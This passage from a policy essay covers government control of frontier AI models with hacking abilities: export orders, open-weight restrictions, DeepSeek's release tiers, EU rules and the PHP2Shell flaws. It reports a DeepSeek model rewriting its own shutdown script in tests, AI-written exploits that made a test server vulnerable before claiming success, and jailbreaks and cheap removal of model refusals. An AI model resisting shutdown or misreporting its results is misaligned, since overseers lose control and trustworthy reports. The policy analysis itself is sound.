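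That warning is self-interested but probably correct. The US government didn't order OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5 after the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it in April. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

The unequal treatment matters because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When Commerce issued its order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. This doesn't prove the order was a punishment. Officials who knew only what Amazon had told them may have been sincerely alarmed, but they published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether alarm or retaliation was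 the motive.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. That explains why the order was based on nationality, but it is a weaker reason for barring citizens of allied countries.

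### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic retrained its classifier, which now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, this made Fable 5 less useful and very little safer, whereas if Sacks was right, it fixed a dangerous vulnerability with a modest loss of usefulness.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as too weak.

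Commerce also obtained promises from Anthropic. In a letter seen by Reuters and described by Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

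Anthropic announced wider commitments of its own. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments will probably outlast any effect of the shutdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown threatened those plans. The company therefore had good reason to agree to more than a court might have required.

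### Is an answer an export?

The order rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department bureau that runs them can privately notify a company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation normally needed for a new rule. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

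An export in the ordinary sense means sending or taking a controlled item out of the country. If Anthropic sent a copy of Fable 5's weights to an office in London, that would clearly be an export.

The regulations also apply within the United States, where a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a deemed export. Letting an Indian engineer in San Francisco work directly with controlled weights would probably be a deemed export to India. Rozenshtein warns that a rule against this could exclude some of the researchers who would fix the safeguards.

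Unlike such employees, customers never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that their access is not a release. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A user of Fable 5 learns about as little about how the model is built as someone renting time on a company's server learns about the server's design.

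The essay addresses Commerce's likely reply that a foreign customer who collects enough of a model's answers does obtain part of the technology, through distillation. It compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should count for a model when it doesn't count for a program.

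The comparison has limits, because distillation is a real risk. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of it, and the government's lawyers could cite that accusation. But distillation requires an enormous number of answers from the model, so the risk would justify limits on unusually heavy users much better than a ban on all foreigners, including those who ask only one question.

Rozenshtein suggests another route, which is to treat the model's answers as technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build controlled hacking software might qualify. The user receives the answer, so this route avoids the difficulty about release. But most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with controlled items, and the Harvard essay notes that Commerce's letter named the two models but did not specify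 any kinds of answer.

In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce cited a provision on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, even though the order applied to foreigners from every country. Another provision it cited allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce had no existing category for model weights, because in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

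In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such use. Writing before the letter was public, he called the government's legal authority plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, calls it "novel and uncertain".

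A court might have decided the question after Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the regulations, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

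Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal question therefore remains open, and Commerce could send the same kind of letter to another company. A shutdown of less than three weeks is likely to end before a court can rule on it.

### The request to OpenAI

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Sobhan reports that OpenAI complied and delayed the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

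This was a gentler intervention than the one against Anthropic, and in some ways a better one. Nobody lost a model they already relied on, and the partners could start work while the government assessed the risks. It also suggests that officials weren't concerned only with Anthropic. But a request is even harder to challenge than an order. Legion had a letter it could take to court, whereas a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had only OpenAI's decision to cooperate. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a competitor that reportedly refused a request.

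### What governs releases now

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

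A coalition from the left and right wanted the review framework published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the big companies knew the rules but many smaller ones didn't. Keeping the hacking tests secret may be justified, because a developer could otherwise train a model to look harmless on them, but that doesn't explain why the procedure must be secret too.

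By 13 October the text had still not appeared. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may share its model with other governments. The executive order does not require companies to take part, but Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description is fair if companies believe that refusing will bring a letter like Anthropic's.

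On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats;
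- an internal team that confirms the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

These checks could help prevent misuse by catching a company that neglects its own safeguards. But they concern how a company supervises itself and don't determine who may use a model. The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and it refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it for Anthropic and called it "a start". Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

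Trump then announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it started work by 16 October with a 120-day deadline, which should fall around mid-February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents.

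For now, American developers release frontier models under a secret voluntary framework and a public voluntary accord, and officials could issue another export order if they are unhappy. Anthropic has also made commitments to the Commerce Department. The government therefore has a good deal of influence over six large companies, but developers have little idea what evidence would lead officials to intervene or what would persuade them to stop.

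### What the order could not reach

The June order affected users worldwide, which alarmed some European lawmakers, but it covered only two models and left out the eight others that reproduced the attack demonstration. Commerce could also have sent letters about seven of those, five of them Anthropic's own and two OpenAI's. It could not have done anything comparable about the eighth, Kimi K2.7, because people already had the weights.

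A longer order might still have delayed access to abilities that only the newest models had. But the delay would have been short for anyone with the hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5's release. This would have been true even if Commerce had put every other American developer under the same order.

The government's framework doesn't appear to deal with this. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. When the article appeared in August, open models did not yet match the best American models. An American company that publishes its weights would be exempt from the review, although this is the only kind of release that no later order can reverse.

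## What controlling open weights would require

To restrict an open-weight model, a government has to act before the developer publishes it or deal with everyone who stores, hosts or uses a copy. This makes the fourth premise, that everyone whose cooperation is needed for control will also restrict access, much harder to satisfy for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### The weakest-link problem

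Suppose six developers can each build a model that writes working exploits. If one publishes its weights, anyone with the hardware to run the model has that capability, even if the other five keep their weights private. Those five can then restrict access only to what their models do better than the published one. Attackers can download the strongest model anyone has published, however cautious the average developer is.

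The timing works the same way. If the six would publish on dates t₁ to t₆, the capability stops being scarce on the earliest of them:

end of scarcity = min(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, t₅, t₆)

Persuading one developer to withhold a model therefore delays attackers only until another developer publishes a comparable one. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and in November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appears to be at least as good at hacking. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, attackers would probably have waited only two or three months longer.

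The number of developers matters too. If each of the six has a 90% chance of withholding its model, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is only 53% (0.9⁶). At 99% each, it is 94%. In practice, each developer's decision depends partly on what the others do. Z.ai has little reason to withhold a model once Moonshot has published a better one, but might agree to withhold it if Moonshot made the same promise.

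### Where a rule could apply

A government could apply a rule at six points between the developer and the user.

| Point of control | What a rule would require | Who could enforce it | Whom it would stop | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model before release, and withhold the weights if it is too dangerous | The developer's own government | Everyone, if all capable developers comply | Anyone who can use another developer's model |
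| Download site | Remove banned models and altered copies of them | The government of the site's country | Casual users | People who have a copy or know another source |
| Cloud company | Refuse to run banned models, and check who rents large machines | The government of the company's country | People who need a large model but own no hardware | Owners of hardware, customers of foreign clouds, users of small models |
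| Chip supply | Get a licence before selling accelerators abroad | Countries that make the chips or the tools for making them | Developers short of computing power for their next model | People running a model that is already public |
| Business user | Disclose the use of certain models, or stop using them | Regulators and government buyers | Law-abiding companies | Criminals |
| Other governments | Apply the same rules at home | Each government in its own country | People who rely on gaps between countries | Anyone in a country that stays out |

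Only a rule for developers can keep a capability from becoming public. The United States could impose one on Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, which all publish weights, but its voluntary review framework apparently leaves open-weight models out. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that it makes no sense to excuse a model from testing because its developer intends to publish its weights. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

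The best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American rule can't stop a Chinese company from publishing in China. An essay in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns that simply shutting down open-weight development in the United States would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Attackers could then still download models with much the same capabilities, and American officials would have less influence over the developers.

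Hugging Face is an American company, so a US ban could force it to remove a model. It could block exact copies by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list of banned files' fingerprints. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the fingerprint, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of altered models whose ancestry is hard to trace. People could also download banned models from file-sharing networks or ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba.

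Cloud companies have more control over the largest models. Few people own the dozen or more accelerators that Kimi K3 needs, so a rule that kept K3 off rented machines would stop many people from using it. A cloud company can easily stop selling K3 as a ready-made service, but finding out what customers run on rented machines is harder and would mean inspecting the confidential work of honest customers too. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, one proposal in Washington would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such a rule would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not a dangerous American model.

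Chip controls work earlier, by making the next model more expensive to train. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls remain useful after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Training needs far more chips than running a finished model, so it is easier to restrict. Results have been limited, though. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. Smugglers have also taken Nvidia chips into China. The controls may have lengthened the lag between open and closed models, but they haven't stopped Chinese developers from publishing models within months of the frontier.

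Rules for business users do the least to prevent misuse, because criminals such as ransomware gangs will not comply with a requirement to disclose on their websites which model they use.

### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

The usual objection to restricting open weights is that bad actors will get them anyway. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while attackers abroad would still download the model.

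MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals still obtain them. A ban on a model that had failed its safety tests could apply to Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies and users would avoid it, as they avoid stolen credit cards. It would also be harder to find, and some people would give up looking.

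In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a gatekeeper blocks 270 harmful projects when substitutes are good, but 216 of them find another model, so control prevents only 54. If a leaky ban made a quarter of those 216 give up, control would prevent 108, twice as many, even though the other three quarters would carry on.

Some restrictions can still be useful despite the weakest-link problem, because they may lead some people to give up. A lone extremist with a laptop might, especially if the only copies left were on sites that could be police traps or full of malware. A ransomware gang probably wouldn't, since it already buys tools on such sites, and an intelligence service probably has its own copy. The 54 extra projects would mostly be the work of amateurs, and someone who needs only one copy can get it from a friend.

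The comparison with guns also understates how hard open weights are to control. A smuggler has to supply each gun separately, whereas one person can copy a model for thousands of others at almost no cost. Child sexual abuse material is a closer comparison because it also consists of files. But nobody has a legitimate need for such material, while many people use powerful open-weight models for defence. A ban on GLM-5.2 would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

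### Two earlier American decisions

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, reported to President Biden on powerful models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks and benefits, judge it against set thresholds, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

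That decision was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it depended on somebody doing the monitoring. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in 2026 are the kind of evidence the agency wanted the government to watch for.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the department published an export rule that covered model weights for the first time. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule applied to certain closed models and excluded any whose developers had released the weights publicly. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. Stopping a company from sending a model's weights abroad achieves little if people there can download a better model. But this exclusion made the rule's scope depend on the least restrained developer, because each stronger open-weight release could free more closed models from control.

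The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, and had not replaced it when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026.

### The argument after Kimi K3

After K3 appeared, some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. According to MacCarthy, they meant to retaliate for alleged distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property in this way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. A ban on these grounds would be poorly aimed at misuse, because it would depend on whether a model was copied rather than on how good it was at hacking.

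Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, Microsoft rents out computers, and Meta publishes weights, so all three had commercial reasons to sign. Their opponents have interests as well. Dean Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which makes its money mainly from closed models. In a widely shared response to Kimi, he called open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes his response.

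*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues against restriction. It recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and an end to export controls that miss their aims at a high cost. It would focus instead on the firms that provide access to models, but that doesn't help when someone runs K3 on their own machines.

Another essay in Just Security argues specifically against export controls on open models. To comply, developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and the controls would still do little about domestic misuse. The essay argues for judging each model separately.

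MacCarthy himself proposes something between a ban and no restriction. Every model, open or closed, American or foreign, would have to meet US safety requirements before anyone could sell or host it in the United States. A Chinese model that met them would be allowed. Of these positions, his is the best aimed at misuse because it distinguishes models by what they can do instead of where they come from.

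The proposal works only if a developer has something to lose in the American market. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them free, so it loses no licence fees if Americans stop downloading them. But it does sell hosted access, and some Chinese developers have started to charge for their weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The more Chinese developers earn from American customers, the more a threat to exclude them will matter.

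### What Washington has done so far

By late November, US officials had imposed no general restrictions or penalties on Chinese AI companies over their open models, according to AsiaOne. On 19 October, however, the Department of Homeland Security had banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

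A bill advancing in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). If it succeeds, companies may switch to American models, but attackers will also have another set of models to choose from.

The House chairmen's report of 20 November on Chinese models makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several:

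- build an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for where models come from, and require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen mainly worry about dependence. They compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, because Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. They think models could be worse, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing its origin. Their proposals would help a bank learn whether its software contains a Chinese model, but would not stop anyone from using one to attack the bank.

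Systematic evaluation is the recommendation most relevant to misuse because defenders would learn sooner what attackers can now do. CNAS (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. It also recommends judging these systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones.

The administration has also considered requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The requirement would affect Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. It was unclear in November whether the plan had much support. The government might also have had to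 disclose its use of a Chinese model, because one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

### China's position

China's government favours open models but hasn't promised to allow every release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but also for stronger awareness of risk and for "security and controllability". It is hard to see how a government could control weights that anyone can download, so the two aims will probably conflict as the models improve.

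Open models serve China's interests abroad. The House chairmen cite a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described how cheap exports could create lasting dependence. But the chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Beijing's motive might be commercial or military rather than to prevent misuse, but keeping the weights private would still make them harder for attackers to get.

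China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They mostly govern what a chatbot may tell Chinese users, and they don't require a developer to show that its weights are safe to publish abroad. For now, companies largely decide for themselves whether publishing is safe. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing weights.

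### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company remained committed to open weights but set out for the first time when it would withhold them. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval to offer a model as a hosted service no longer implies approval to release its weights.

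DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. It makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be exceptionally good at hacking.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
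| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk, a test without external filters, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | An analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

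The red lines are levels of danger that a model must not reach. DeepSeek takes them from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) confirms that the ethics committee must approve any open-weight release at L2 or above. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's departments, and can invite outside experts.

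This is a significant change for a company known for giving its models away, and it shows that one of the developers whose cooperation matters most accepts that some weights should stay private. But the tiers, like any measure of marginal risk, depend on a moving baseline. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model while DeepSeek's is in L2, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and DeepSeek can release it under the standard procedure. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will also record each model's cumulative contribution to risk, which could correct for the moving baseline if the company gives the cumulative figure enough weight.

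L3 may rarely apply while open-weight models trail by several months. But a model can catch up in one area first, as GLM-5.3 did at finding known software flaws. Whether DeepSeek would have put a model like that in L3 depends on which hacking tests the company chose.

Requiring a test without filters is sensible, because testing only the filtered version can make the published weights look safer than they are. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. But as ChinaTechNews describes the policy, DeepSeek removes only the filters outside the model. An attacker would also train away the refusals inside it, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

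Outsiders will find the safety margin hard to check. DeepSeek promises to publish a statement with each model on why it was safe to publish, but not the full analysis behind the margin, and it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. It is also unclear whether the policy is in force, because 观察者网 found on 4 December, a day after publication, that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

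### The European Union's rules

The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of open-weight models. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act places fewer requirements on most open models. If a developer releases the weights under a genuinely free licence and publishes basic information about the model, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

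This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, including developers based in China.

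The EU AI Act doesn't forbid developers from publishing powerful weights, but the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. In principle, this comes close to MacCarthy's proposal to make safety a condition of market access. A recall can remove the model from European companies' products, but it can't delete the copies on attackers' machines.

These duties usually do not apply to someone who strips out a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The House chairmen put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model at a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of its training cost. Criminal law may still apply to what that person does with the model afterwards.

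### What the United States and China would have to agree

American and Chinese developers make the strongest open and closed models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly everyone now able to publish a frontier capability. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical", and notes that the two countries already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. The two governments were due to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026.

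To keep a capability scarce, an agreement would have to cover at least the following:

- the capabilities that count as too dangerous to publish, defined by what a model can do in tests, such as taking over a well-defended network;
- how hard the testers must try, including whether they remove the model's refusals and how much they spend on further training;
- the treatment of models over the limit, which would stay on their developers' servers with filters and user checks;
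- the security of those servers, since a thief could publish the weights that a developer had withheld;
- the date or conditions for lifting a restriction, for example once software companies have repaired the flaws a model can find.

User checks matter because attackers could get around an agreement that covered only downloads. If a Chinese company kept its weights private but sold unfiltered access to anyone, attackers could buy that access.

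Some parts of an agreement on publishing weights would be unusually easy to verify. Publication is visible to everyone, and the other side can download and test a model the day it is released. Inspectors also wouldn't need to find every secret model, because criminals can't use a model that stays secret. A limit on training would be harder to check, because a developer could break it inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

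Discovering a violation doesn't reverse it, so the most important checks have to happen before release, when the developer has the only copy. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, which shows that a Chinese developer can let Western governments examine a model early. Under an agreement, Chinese testers would presumably want the same access to Meta's models.

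A developer might submit a weak version for testing and publish a stronger one. To guard against this, the testers could record the digital fingerprint of the files they examined, and anyone could compare it with the fingerprint of the published files. A deliberate leak would be harder to deal with. If the weights of a restricted model appeared on a file-sharing network, its developer could blame hackers, and the other government might never learn the truth. Each country would therefore want some assurance about the other's security, yet neither would want to show a rival exactly how it protects its most valuable files.

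Testers also need to know a lot about hacking or biological weapons to tell whether a model can help with them. The two governments could agree on the kind of test and the passing score while keeping their own questions secret, but each would have to trust the other's results. They could instead write tests together, using problems that neither considers sensitive, but these tests might miss the most dangerous abilities.

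Other countries would eventually have to join. Developers in France and the United Arab Emirates also release open-weight models, and as training becomes cheaper, more companies will be able to reach any given level of capability. The two governments could use access to chips and to their own markets to persuade other countries to join, but the agreement would become harder to maintain each year.

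The United States is in a weak position to propose any of this while its own framework exempts open-weight models. It would be asking China to review releases that American companies can make without review. Any limit would also have to be set above the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because those abilities are already widely available and no agreement can reverse that.

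## What central control costs, and the alternatives to it

Even if an agreement kept the most dangerous weights on their developers' servers, somebody would still have to decide who may use them. The fifth premise of the argument for control is that the harm avoided outweighs the drawbacks. Some of the drawbacks already affect people whose requests a filter refuses. Others would arise only if a company or a government abused its position, and those are easy to leave out of a cost-benefit calculation.

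### Defenders who have to ask permission

Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models after its July break-in has become the standard example of how filters hinder defenders. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) generalises from it that the guardrails on closed models can make it impossible to use them to find and fix holes in other people's software. "Impossible" is too strong, since incident responders approved for OpenAI's Daybreak can now get much of this help. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access for defenders with few resources.

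A subsidy doesn't help people who never apply, though, and a school's only IT technician may not know it exists. Truth on the Market argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to check all of them for phishing and suspicious activity. This is a good argument against banning open weights but a much weaker one against restricting frontier models, because spotting a phishing email doesn't take a frontier model.

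Outside testers need more access than ordinary customers, but nobody has settled how much. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to give "appropriate access" without defining it, and developers hesitate to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is also their regulator. If outsiders can't test a gatekeeper's filters properly, the public has to rely on the gatekeeper's own claim that they work. Avoiding this problem would take little effort, since the testers are few and easy to identify.

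*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an early case for broad access, argued that wider participation would let people with more kinds of expertise find and counter threats, as had already happened in computer security. An emergency in one of the web's main programming languages tested that idea in October 2026.

### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, over 70% of websites use PHP. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the maintainers' account. A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while repairing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking third-party PHP extensions.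 The security team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on a repair, and let the work stall and restart for months.

AI-assisted audits ended the delay. The security firm Calif began one with OpenAI's funding on 30 July, and on 11 August it reported a way to take over a server through the old problem. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August.

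Accounts differ on whether this took special access. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, credits a programme that gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cyber models. But Constantin reports that Calif, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, said it needed only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Both accounts can be true, because the PHP Foundation used Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits that others sent in.

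If Calif is right, a criminal with the same patience and knowledge of PHP might have found the flaw too, and somebody may have done so. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it identified an attempted attack dated 17 October, three days before word of the flaws began spreading online.

However, restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to approved users might not have prevented the discovery, since OpenAI found the problem on the same day as Calif and doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own models. Restrictions would more likely hurt smaller projects that no AI company thinks to audit.

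The repair took 71 days from Calif's report, even though the Foundation treated it as the top priority. AI had sped up the search far more than the repair. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce the flaw before reaching a verdict. Between July and mid-October they published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Broad access to AI gives such a team more help but also more reports to read.

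The secret lasted until two days before the planned release. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. The PHP Foundation says the software company Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

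The attacks came more slowly than many had feared. Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, wrote ten hours after disclosure that thousands of supposed exploits were circulating and that none worked against an ordinary PHP server. In some cases the AI that wrote the exploit had made the test server vulnerable before reporting success. Taylor could judge only the public exploits, and the Foundation confirms that a working private exploit for default settings existed. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

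Defenders therefore had days to install the fix. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may not receive a patch. Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 (15%) ran versions so old that PHP's developers no longer fix them.

Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October release and was still unfixed on the morning of 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Later that day, PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which involved an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

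### Countries and firms outside the gate

The June order against Anthropic showed foreign customers that they could lose an American model overnight. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, advertising access without borders, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. It describes both announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may have been, but training a model takes longer than a day or two. The paper also reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Low prices probably explain much of that rise.

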